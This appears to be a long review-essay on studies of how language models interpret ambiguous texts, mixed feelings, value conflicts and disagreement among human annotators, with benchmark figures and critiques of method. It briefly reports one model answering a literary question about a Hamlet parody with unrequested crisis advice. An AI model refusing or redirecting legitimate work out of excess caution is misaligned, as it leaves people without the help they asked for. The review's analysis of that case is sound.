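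But a guess can be useful and still leave the question open, if the reply includes how weak the evidence is and what else could be true. Models also settled on one main answer when the question did not ask for a verdict. One of Yuan and colleagues' third-person questions ended "What might be going on?", which invites several answers. Still, 30 of the 36 replies to third-person questions centred on one favoured answer.

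A best guess about Alex should also depend on evidence about him. The narrator's distress when asking for the third time is not such evidence, yet the replies became more reassuring as the conversation went on. The stories report only what Alex said and did, not what the narrator feared. If they included the narrator's fears, one could defend part of the effect of social anxiety, since Fong and colleagues cite research in which socially anxious people tended to read ambiguous events negatively, and a wise listener might discount their fears. A model could comfort the narrator by acknowledging how hard it is not to know, without expressing more confidence about Alex's motives.

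Neither study asked people the questions it asked the models. Psychologists have long found that people infer motives from thin evidence, so friends may settle on an answer to such questions as often as models do. The results do support a criticism of the replies themselves. They are often more definite than the facts allow, and how definite they are changes even when the facts stay the same.

### Texts with more than one reading

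The reader of a written text can at least examine all the evidence. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) collected 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, each with an ideal answer, and tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one question, a speaker says they have a ton of backstory to give, and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." The model has to explain what the listener is implying. "Drop" could mean "release", as when a band drops an album, or "leave out", so the listener may be asking for the story or refusing to hear it. An answer must include both readings to get full credit.

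DeepSeek R1 described the listener as impatient and not wanting the backstory. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the listener as friendly and wanting to hear everything. Gemini mentioned the other sense of "drop" but dismissed it in this context, perhaps with some reason, since the slang sense fits well with "lore". Still, the two models drew opposite conclusions about the listener's mood from the same few words, which establish neither. The best-guess defence is weak here, because a user who consulted both models would get two confident and incompatible guesses.

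It is harder to say how often the strongest models do this. Human assessors gave 72% of the available marks to Claude Fable 5, 64% to Gemini and 60% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but those totals also cover logic, grammar and literary history. Foster and colleagues report scores in 27 categories, but none covers ambiguity alone. The assessors could also see which model had written each answer, and nobody outside the project took the test for comparison.

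Leaving a text open is not always right, either. Another LALA question quotes Othello calling Desdemona "excellent wretch" and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions. It shows none, because Othello has no suspicions yet and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. A model that offered jealousy as one possible reading would be wrong.

A third item rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot's reply. All 17 models scored zero because none adequately explained how the new style changed the speech and made it a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. That caution is understandable when a model can't see who is writing, but the reply didn't answer the literary question.

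LALA also complicates the earlier finding that post-training narrows the range of meanings in a model's translations. DeepSeek V3 scored about 3% before post-training and 41% after. A model trained only to predict text may produce varied readings but be unable to explain them when asked. The comparison is rough because the untuned models had tighter limits on answer length.

Context from outside a text can change its interpretation too. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had language models write allegories of 27 historical events without naming the people or places involved. Other models interpreted the stories as a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the intended event in 26% of cases as a critic and 63% as a historian, a role that included an explicit instruction to look for historical connections. The critic's lower score is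 not necessarily a failure, because only identifying the event counted as correct, and a critic may reasonably read a story as being about grief or ambition.

Including a name in the prompt also affected the results. GPT-5, as a deep reader, identified 45% of the events with no further information, 57% when the prompt included an author's name, and 61% when it included a reader's name. An author's name is fair evidence because it suggests where and when a story comes from, while a reader's name gives no information about what the author meant. But Ahuja and colleagues chose both kinds of name to fit the culture of the event, so either could serve as a hint. The result shows that these models' interpretations respond to context, but not that the models weigh it well.

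If several readings of a text can be right, a test has to grade answers on something other than their conclusions. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose building such tests with literary scholars, who can disagree with an interpretation and still recognise that it is well supported. Their example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which an elderly housekeeper, Madam Bæk, reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city of the Bible. One reader might connect the image to her failing health and approaching death, while another might enjoy the comedy of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen, and both readings can be right.

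Hershcovich and colleagues propose that scholars judge three things separately: whether the answer contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects the evidence to the reading and deals with alternatives, and how plausible each scholar finds the reading. Scholars would divide their confidence between readings that exclude each other, as with "drop the lore", and grade each reading separately when several can coexist, as in Blixen. They would also challenge the model's claims to see whether it revises weak ones and defends strong ones. Otherwise, a model could learn to sound cautious, or to give up a good reading whenever someone objects. Hershcovich and colleagues present no results, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether scholars can make these judgments reliably.

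### Leaving something open on purpose

People interpret ambiguity, but they also create it in jokes, poems and tactful remarks. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) studied this ability with the parlour game Dixit in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, the only one of these studies to compare models with people directly. One player, the storyteller, gives a clue to a surreal picture, and the others try to find that picture among several. The storyteller scores only if some of them succeed and others fail, so a good clue must be neither too obvious nor too obscure.

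A human player gave the clue "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*, for a card showing a long-haired woman in a cloak in the snow. Three of the four other players found the card. GLM-4.6V-Flash offered "A woman in a long blue cloak" for the same card, and Gemma 3 offered "Lost in wintry contemplation".

The researchers collected clues from six open models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, for 350 rounds that people had played online. When the prompt gave only the rules, between 28% (Gemma) and 93% (GLM) of a model's clues were too specific, compared with 2% of people's clues. In a fuller prompt, the researchers instructed the models to consider how other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language. GLM's share then fell to 12%, and 98% of Gemma's clues counted as well judged, about the same as for people.

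Two Gemini models made these ratings, after the researchers had checked the models against five human annotators on 150 clues. The Gemini models' guesses cast some doubt on Gemma's apparent success. Under the fuller prompt, they found the right card for 87% of Gemma's clues but only 34% of the human ones. A clue rated as suitably ambiguous can therefore still give the answer away, at least to another language model. The Gemini models may share associations with Gemma that human players don't.

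Human and model clues differed most clearly in their use of cultural knowledge. About 43% of the human clues referred to a song, story, famous person or something similar, compared with 4% of the models' clues, and the fuller prompt made almost no difference. Such references are useful in Dixit because some players will recognise them and others won't. The comparison isn't quite even, since human storytellers chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, while the models had to use the card they were given. Kommers and colleagues expect that larger models could manage the task, but did not test any.

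Ahuja and colleagues tested larger models in a similar game, though with no human players. Between 52% and 76% of the models' clues were so obvious that every other player found the card. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 wrote "Too many heads of department", a decent pun that gives the card away.

The researchers then gave two players the same set of little-known stories and told each that the other had them. This let a storyteller allude to something only one other player would recognise. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. When GPT-5 was not told that another player had the stories, it used them in only 20% of its clues, compared with 93% when it was told. It could remember earlier rounds, but its reasoning summaries seldom showed signs that it had worked out who else had the stories.

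In the hardest test, a model had to write stories about a banned subject so that a friendly critic would recognise the subject and a censor would miss it. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 2.2 successes in up to ten attempts. It succeeded by writing dry official manuals instead of stories, which the censor took at face value and the critic read as parody. GPT-5 never succeeded when the censor had been told that the author was disloyal.

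## Can models recognise a person who is torn?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether anyone can feel happy and sad at the same moment. The influential circumplex model places emotions around a circle, with happiness and sadness near opposite ends of a line from pleasant to unpleasant. A person's state at any moment is a single point. Russell and Carroll, who defended this model, concluded in 1999 that any degree of happiness rules out sadness. The rival evaluative space model treats positive and negative feeling as separate processes that usually work against each other but can both be active at once.

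Evidence of mixed feelings depends partly on how researchers ask about them. When people rate themselves on a scale from "not happy" to "happy", many take the low end to mean sad and the middle to mean neutral. Someone who feels nothing in particular may then mark the middle of both the happiness and sadness scales, and seem to have mixed feelings. Carroll and Russell avoided this by first asking people whether they felt happy at all, then asking only those who said yes how happy they were. They asked about sadness in the same way, and only 11% of people reported both.

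Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, put these stricter questions to people in more bittersweet situations. In everyday situations, most people felt either happy or sad. But many felt both when they had just graduated, moved out of their student dormitory, or watched *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father uses jokes and games to shield his son from the horrors of a concentration camp. Some might have been switching quickly between the two. In later experiments, however, viewers pressed one button when they felt happy and another when they felt sad, and they spent more time pressing both during bittersweet scenes than during others. Mixed feelings therefore seem to be real, although Larsen and colleagues expected them to be unstable and often brief.

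A conflict between values can last much longer. Suppose the woman who nursed her father had moved him to a care home because her child fell ill. She might be certain that she chose rightly and still regret breaking her promise. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such cases in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". He thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). If two of her beliefs conflict and she discovers that one is false, she has no reason to keep it. But an obligation can be outweighed without being mistaken. It can then leave what philosophers call a moral remainder, such as regret or a sense that she owes her father something.

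Williams had to explain how both obligations could be real without contradiction. Let a stand for keeping the promise and b for caring for the child. A common principle, agglomeration, holds that if she ought to do a and ought to do b, she ought to do both. Another holds that she can do whatever she ought to do. Together they give

O(a), O(b) → O(a and b) → she can do both a and b

which is false. Williams kept both obligations and gave up agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that such conflicts exist but finds this solution too crude, and would let obligations combine on condition that a person can fulfil them together. Fives (2024) raises a different difficulty. Even if the promise remained a reason after it lost, a further step is needed to explain why she should feel regret for not acting on it. A listener who understands her should therefore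 expect that she may have regrets, without assuming that she must.

### One dilemma, eleven characters

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models recognise this kind of conflict. It uses 345 dilemmas from published case studies in medicine, business, journalism and government. For each dilemma, GPT-4o drafted a disputed action, a value on either side, and descriptions of eleven characters who weigh the two values differently. People then checked and revised the drafts. The researchers used the resulting 3,795 perspectives to test 14 models, including four reasoning models.

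One dilemma concerns Dr. Lao, a psychiatrist who treats transgender adolescents. Few doctors in his area provide hormone therapy, and he is considering training to provide it himself. His 15-year-old patient Jessie hopes he will. But she has stopped discussing her worries about transitioning, and he wonders whether she fears he would delay her treatment if he heard them. If he provides the hormones, patients may see him as a gatekeeper and confide in him less. The disputed action is getting the training, with better access to care as the value in favour and trust between patient and therapist as the value against.

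The models had to say whether "Character A" would consider the action acceptable, and could answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". The description of the character fixed the expected answer:

| Type of character | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | Puts access first and is willing to sacrifice trust | Yes, without discomfort |
| Narrow preference | Puts access first but is uneasy about trust | Yes, with discomfort |
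| Equal weight | Values access and trust equally | Ambiguous |
| Complete change | Used to put trust first, now puts access first | No before, Yes now |
| Partial change | Used to put access first, now values both equally | Yes before, Ambiguous now |
| Doubt without change | Considered giving up the priority on access but kept it | Yes before and now |

Every type except equal weight also has a counterpart who starts from the opposite value, which makes eleven characters. For characters whose values stayed the same, the models were also asked whether the decision would cause the character mental or emotional discomfort.

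These are some of the results, as percentages of expected answers:

| | Equal weight | Narrow preference | Discomfort, narrow preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.06 | 95.36 | 98.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.01 | 95.22 | 94.58 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.46 | 96.96 | 94.70 |
| Mistral-123B | 62.90 | 85.22 | 86.21 |
| Two people, 50 dilemmas | 96.00 | 88.50 | 97.50 |

GPT-5 almost always identified which value would narrowly win, and almost always recognised that the decision would hurt. But when neither value won, it usually chose a side. Mistral-123B, which was older than GPT-5 and less accurate overall, scored highest of all 14 models on these evenly balanced cases.

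Random guessing among the three answers would score 33% in the first column. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 scored lower than that, so they must have been biased against answering "Ambiguous". A model that always identified the slightest preference but never answered "Ambiguous" would score 100% for narrow preference and 0% for equal weight, an average of 50%. On this average, GPT-5 scores 60%, Claude Sonnet 4 73%, Mistral-123B 74% and the two people 92%. Some models were simply more likely than others to answer "Ambiguous", but even the best scored well below the two people.

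The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1, date from August 2025, so their scores don't measure what current systems can do.

### People whose values have changed

Lee and colleagues also report that models have trouble when a character's values change. When the change was partial, models were on average 42.95 points less accurate about the character's present view than about the earlier one. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, 66.43 points.

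The 14 models could follow a change of mind, but they often failed to answer "Ambiguous", which is always the expected answer about the present when a partial change has left the character undecided. After a complete change, the expected answer is "Yes" or "No", and the models were right about the present view more than 92% of the time on average, so the change itself probably wasn't the main difficulty.

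GPT-5's results for partial change suggest that it can recognise equal commitment more often than its low score for equal weight indicates. It answered "Ambiguous" for 60% of the characters who had come to value both sides equally, compared with 24% of those whose description mentioned no change, although both groups now hold the same values. Perhaps the story of the change made the balance clearer, or perhaps it helped that the model had to describe the earlier and present views side by side.

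The weaker models also often missed when a character had doubts for a while but kept their original view. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was right about these characters' earlier view 89% of the time but about their present view only 32% of the time. The four reasoning models were right about the present view 77% to 87% of the time.

### Taking a side too early

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause of these errors in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. In one dilemma, George wants Mary to mislead a seller so that a nonprofit can make a lower down payment. The character gives both values equal weight, but Qwen3-32B wrote that the character "prioritizes integrity" and concluded that the answer was probably "No". The researchers use "early commitment" for settling on an answer after considering only one side, and "overcommitment" for then continuing to neglect the other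 side. Both were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, partly because a language model did the labelling, following written definitions. Also, any definite answer counts as wrong for an equal-weight character, so the label "committed too early" nearly restates the error. A better test of the explanation would be to make the model argue for each side before answering and see whether it then answered "Ambiguous" more often.

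Some of the reasoning did consider both sides. In another dilemma, Carole will lose her job unless someone debits a customer's account without permission. Qwen3-32B wrote that the character might regard this as "a necessary evil", then answered "No". Claude Sonnet 4's answers were more consistent with its reasoning. It tended to answer "Ambiguous" when its reasoning was uncertain and to give a definite answer when its reasoning was confident. Habits that help with mathematics, such as checking earlier steps, were less common in successful reasoning than in unsuccessful reasoning.

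Models might also be replacing the character's values with their own. To test this, the researchers compared each model's answers without a character to its answers after reading about a character with a narrow preference. For pairs of values that occurred in more than 16 dilemmas, a model that strongly favoured one value was somewhat harder to move towards the other (a correlation of −0.24, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). When they included the rarer pairs, the correlation was close to zero (0.05). So there is only weak evidence that the models' own values interfered.

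### A torn person still has to decide

Dr. Lao either takes the training or he doesn't, even if he values access and trust equally. A model that answers "Yes" may be predicting his decision rather than denying that he is torn. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because someone can find an action acceptable without preferring it. A person who values both sides equally might well find either taking or declining the training acceptable.

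Some of CLASH's expected answers are hard to defend. In one dilemma, Shiraine has done Jeremy several favours and now wants him to falsify receipts. The model is asked whether a character who values integrity and returning favours equally would find it acceptable to refuse. DeepSeek-3.1 answered yes. This is an error in CLASH, but it is hard to imagine someone deeply committed to integrity being unsure whether refusing is acceptable.

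Lee and colleagues could reply that "Ambiguous" was one of the options, and that the two people who took the test chose it for 96% of the equal-weight characters. They also point out that a definite answer can do serious harm when the stakes are high and the person is really undecided. The human result suggests that ordinary readers understand the question as the researchers intended, but it comes from only two people and 50 dilemmas. Those two people also answered questions about every type of character, so they may have learned from the contrasts between descriptions, whereas the models saw one description at a time.

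The researchers also report almost perfect agreement between the people who prepared and labelled the data (0.985 on a scale where 1 is perfect). One would expect this, because reviewers revised each description until its intended answer was evident, and removed words like "often" and "sometimes" that made a priority less clear. The agreement shows that the descriptions are clear, but real people who are torn rarely describe themselves so neatly, and observers may disagree about them. The choice of dilemmas may have lowered the models' scores too. Before building the full dataset, the researchers tested GPT-4o on a sample and kept only websites where it scored below 60% on at least one type of character.

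A larger problem is that researchers define ambivalence in different ways. Moore and Martin (2022) list it among about ten names for feeling positive and negative emotions together, whereas Lee and colleagues use it to mean indecision caused by competing values. But a person can make a decision and still feel ambivalent, like the mother who broke her promise. In that sense, the characters with a narrow preference are ambivalent too, and GPT-5 recognised their discomfort 98.61% of the time. Older models were less reliable. GPT-4o recognised the discomfort in 93% of cases when the character chose the action, but in only 49% when the character decided against it.

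GPT-5's result shows that it could connect a stated conflict with the emotional discomfort it causes, and could tell a conflicted character from one who had no qualms. But even this result doesn't show that GPT-5 could detect a conflict from someone's behaviour, because the descriptions come close to stating the answer. They were supposed to avoid the word "discomfort", yet one of Dr. Lao's characters acts "despite this discomfort" and another has "a lingering sense of unease".

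CLASH has no discomfort score for the equal-weight characters, where it would be most informative. If GPT-5 had answered "No, and the decision would trouble her" about most of them, its 24% result would reflect a tendency to give verdicts. If it had predicted no discomfort, it would have missed the conflict altogether.

### The words people choose for their own feelings

The characters in CLASH are invented, and researchers chose their values. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with what real people said about themselves. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the writers named their emotions, as in "I feel embarrassed". They removed the 251 different emotion words and had 14 models fill in the blanks. The most capable model was GPT-4o, so these results are also old.

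GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. Exact matching is strict, so the researchers also gave each word a profile listing its associations with eight basic emotions, such as fear and trust, and with positive or negative feeling. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile. GPT-4o's word had the same profile as the writer's 39% of the time, or 44% with examples. Telling models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

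These scores partly measure skill at guessing missing words. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters, was trained to fill in blanks, and it matched the writer's exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o did when given no examples. The larger models' errors are more informative. These models overused words like "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated" where people wrote "restless", "panicked" or "disheartened", and they often chose milder words, such as "afraid" for "terrified" and "angry" for "furious".

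The researchers then took 213 posts where GPT-4o's word had a different profile from the writer's and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They judged both equally good for 5 and reached no majority for 22. All three agreed on only 36% of the posts.

GPT-4o's wrong answers were often plausible enough to convince experts, so a score of 31% greatly understates how well it followed the posts. But the experts were judging which word suited the text and their theories of emotion, so their preference doesn't mean that GPT-4o knew the writers' feelings better than the writers did. When the experts preferred the writer's word, they most often explained that it fitted better with other words in the post. They gave this reason less often when they preferred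 GPT-4o's word. A writer may also choose a word because of something she never mentions, which neither a model nor an expert could recover from the post.

Several posts describe mixed feelings. A software developer who had finished a project after two years of working alone wrote of feeling elated and depressed at the same time, with "a sort of loss". In another post, a parent recalls feeling relief when a judge sentenced their son to death, along with agonising regret and a longing to start again with the little boy he once was. Shu and colleagues don't report a separate score for such posts, so their results can't show whether models do worse on mixed feelings than on simple ones.

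Having a model fill in one blank at a time is also a poor way to test whether it recognises mixed feelings. One writer's sister nearly couldn't get treatment for a dangerous pregnancy, because her state banned abortion soon after she was treated. She was safe, but the writer felt guilty about being thankful for the timing. The test sentence described the writer as "___ but also livid". The missing word was "sad", and GPT-4o answered "relieved". This counts as a mistake, but the rest of the post suggests that the writer was sad, relieved, guilty and angry at once. A better test would have the model describe everything the writer seemed to feel, and let the writer say what it had missed.

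## Do models know how people disagree?

The three emotion experts who compared GPT-4o's words with the Reddit writers' own agreed unanimously on only 36% of the posts. Researchers who build datasets usually settle such disagreements by majority vote and treat the result as the "gold" answer. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that this often throws away information. A vote makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but less sense for another of her examples, in which somebody asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent". A reader could fairly take that as a yes or a no.

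Plank chose the term "human label variation" for differences in interpretation that are not mistakes, because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. Majority labels leave out this variation, so a model trained on them learns the same thing from a three-to-two vote as from a five-to-zero vote.

Separating genuine disagreement from error requires more than collecting labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained their labels, and later judged whether each explanation was valid. If no annotator finds any explanation for a label valid, the label is probably a mistake.

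*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) goes further, arguing that researchers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values. Researchers had first treated it as noise, then as a signal that could improve models. The paper focuses mainly on the human ratings used in post-training. It cites research that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two public collections of such ratings, with fewer than a quarter of those cases due purely to error. Yet most major collections use one rater per example or merge several ratings into one, so a model gets the same reward for a decisive answer whether the raters agreed or split. For cases where a system has to give a single answer, the paper points to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

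### Comparing a model with a crowd

Suppose ten people label a sarcastic comment, and six choose amusement while four choose annoyance. A model that labels the comment ten times and chooses amusement every time gets a perfect score against the majority label.

To measure what it missed, researchers treat both sets of answers as probability distributions, here p = (0.6, 0.4) for the people and q = (1, 0) for the model. Entropy, the measure of variety in the Chinese translation tests, shows how divided each set is. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two labels gives 1 instead of 0.69. The people's entropy is 0.97 and the model's is 0. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, by comparing each with their average, m = (0.8, 0.2):

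JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

The people's sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2), or 0.15. The model's is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32. The divergence is half of the total, or 0.24. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical and 1 if they had no label in common.

The two measures can give different results. A model that answered amusement 40% of the time and annoyance 60% would get the majority answer wrong, yet it would match the people's entropy exactly and have a divergence of only 0.03.

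### Emotions in Reddit comments

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 2,000 comments from GoEmotions. Three to five people had labelled each comment in this dataset, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Four models each labelled every comment 40 times, and a second dataset brought the total to 640,000 responses. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, the small 2019 model that did well at filling in emotion words, in a version fine-tuned (trained further) on GoEmotions labels.

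| Model | Average divergence from people | Correlation with people's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.47 |

For example, the divergence is 0.5 when people split evenly between amusement and annoyance and a model splits evenly between amusement and disapproval. The last column compares two rankings of the comments, one by how much people disagreed and one by how much the model's answers varied. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

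Much of the divergence has little to do with disagreement among annotators. The four models' average divergence ranged from 0.31 to 0.56 even on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion. The prompt was to select all the emotions that applied, and a model that always answered both "gratitude" and "joy" when annotators chose only "gratitude" would score 0.31. RoBERTa averaged 0.10 on these comments, perhaps because it had learned how GoEmotions annotators use the labels. It may also have been trained on some of the test comments, since the researchers describe drawing them from the whole collection.

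The human distributions are rough estimates too. If 60% of all readers would choose amusement and the rest annoyance, three annotators would be unanimous 28% of the time. A model that predicted the true split exactly would get an average divergence of about 0.09, not 0.

The correlations are harder to explain away, because RoBERTa did twice as well on the same rough data. The four models predicted only weakly which comments would divide people. However, none of them was among the strongest models available in 2026, and Inoshita and colleagues gave them no labelled comments to learn from.

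The models did best on emotions that people name outright. For gratitude, the correlation between how often people and models chose the label was 0.63 to 0.76, depending on the model, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. The researchers scored each emotion on how closely its name resembled the comments expressing it and how often those comments contained words associated with it. Models tended to agree more with people on emotions with higher scores (a correlation of 0.51 across the 28 labels). A reader can recognize gratitude from the word "thanks" but usually has to infer approval from what the writer is responding to. Relief was among the weakest, at 0.13 to 0.16, though only 26 comments expressed it.

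Similarly, in the second dataset, models predicted how pleasant people would find a sentence much better than how exciting they would find it or how much in control it would make them feel. Some of this difference may come from the annotators, since no model can predict a label well if people apply it inconsistently.

A model can also get a low average divergence by answering cautiously. Qwen3-8B had the lowest, partly because it chose "neutral" 16 percentage points more often than people did. The other three models overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 points.

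### Why forty answers are not forty people

Inoshita and colleagues say that sampling a model repeatedly doesn't simulate a group of annotators. All 40 answers come from the same parameters. If a model gives amusement a probability of 0.9, more samples will only confirm that number and won't reveal that 40% of readers are annoyed.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Raising it from 0 to 1 reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's divergence from 0.62 to 0.58, but a model can answer more randomly without knowing where people differ. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with human entropy stayed at about 0.21 throughout.

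One person's labels are also related across comments. A reader who hears sarcasm as hostile in one comment will probably hear it that way in the next. Separate samples from a model are not linked in this way. The ninth answer to one comment is no more related to the ninth answer to the next comment than to any other answer to it.

A model might still be able to predict how people divide even if its samples don't show it, just as a person who finds a joke funny can predict that half the room won't. The simplest way to find out is to ask it what proportion of people would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with sampling. On contested items, the model's stated estimate was closer to the human split than its samples were in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was better for predicting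 the majority label.

### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning improves such estimates. They tested 60 combinations of five model sizes (from 8 to 671 billion parameters), three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting a distribution, and prompts with or without worked examples. The reasoning models came from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose post-training relied on checkable answers. They were compared with ordinary assistants built on the same base models, which either answered at once or reasoned step by step first when prompted to.

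The items came from collections about hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and emotion. On contested items, between a third and a half of the annotators had disagreed with the majority. These are the average errors in the predicted share, in percentage points, for prompts without examples:

| Task | Assistant, at once | Assistant, step by step | Reasoning model | Fine-tuned ModernBERT |
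|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 27 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 | 15 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 | 15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 | 14 |

On contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than ordinary assistants in only 18% of comparisons. Telling an assistant to reason step by step improved its estimate 70% of the time. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely helped.

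Ni and colleagues' table supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that training on checkable answers harms the modelling of disagreement. The reasoning models did worse than assistants that reasoned step by step. They did better than assistants that answered at once on four of the five tasks, but when the prompt included examples, they did worse than those assistants on four of the five. On a random sample of items, most of them less contested, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons. The smaller reasoning models, which have "Distill" in their names, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so only the largest is a direct test of the training's effect. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

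The researchers' reading of 40 examples suggests a plausible cause. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary assistant considered people with different backgrounds. Training on mathematics and code rewards the search for a single right answer. It may also teach a model to be confident about the majority label when it should be predicting how people split. For example, a model can be correctly certain that most people chose "hateful" even though 40% chose otherwise.

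Answering "50%" every time would beat every language model average in the table, because the true share on a contested item is never more than 17 points from half. This isn't a fair comparison, since the models weren't told the items were contested, but it shows how often they predicted agreement where people disagreed. It also makes ModernBERT's best result less impressive. This small model probably scored 9 on the contested helpfulness ratings by predicting something near half for everything, since its uncertainty on a random sample of helpfulness ratings had almost no correlation with people's (0.003). On emotion and hate speech, its uncertainty did follow people's, so it had learned something about what divides them on those subjects.

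A result from the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition also suggests that methods that work well for mathematical problems may not carry over to human disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues report that one team tried one such method, generating several answers and selecting the best, and it helped little. Averaging the answers did help.

### Predicting particular people

The competition's second task was to predict how each annotator would label each item. In one example from its sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6.

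The winning system showed a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, asked it to label the new item as that person would, and combined the predictions across annotators into a distribution. The other two top systems also built their distributions from predictions about individuals. This is much closer to asking many people than sampling a model repeatedly is, because each prediction draws on a particular person's habits.

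Predicting how individual people will judge a text is still difficult. For irony in Twitter and Reddit posts, the winning system got 29% of individual judgments wrong, compared with 32% for always giving the most common label. The gain was larger for sarcasm, where the average error fell from 24% to 16% of the scale. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so these results don't show whether a system can predict the judgments of people it wasn't trained on.

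Annotators' past labels helped the winning system a lot, but their age, gender and other demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results from including nationality and ethnicity. Still, the winner's result is a reason for caution about using a model to represent a group's views, because people in the same group can label very differently.

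*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) describes studies of four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities, and concludes that models misrepresent such groups and flatten the differences within them. Suppose a model answers 100 times as an elderly widow. It misrepresents widows if its typical answer isn't what they would say. It flattens them if its typical answer is right but it hardly ever gives the answer of a widow who is relieved, or furious with her husband for dying. An average can hide flattening completely, because fifty people who answer 1 and fifty who answer 5 have the same mean as a hundred who answer 3. The paper also objects to prompts that name only an identity, because they treat it as though it determined the person's views. The four models are now old, so these results are weak evidence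 of how much newer ones flatten.

### Many models with similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that several different models could stand in for a crowd if one model can't. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each. They converted the answers to lists of numbers and measured their similarity with the cosine. For the 25 models they describe in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. A plot of the metaphors about time showed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

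*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. For example, a metaphor about a river and one about a thief who steals hours express different ideas, but both are short, literary and about time. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some convergence remains. Answers to different requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look remarkable, but Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison with unrelated requests as only a guide to the scale.

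The two clusters didn't hold up, and the metaphors now look more uniform. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each answer compared time to, 90% of the answers from 43 of the original models mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. For 15 newer models, 81% of the answers mentioned a river.

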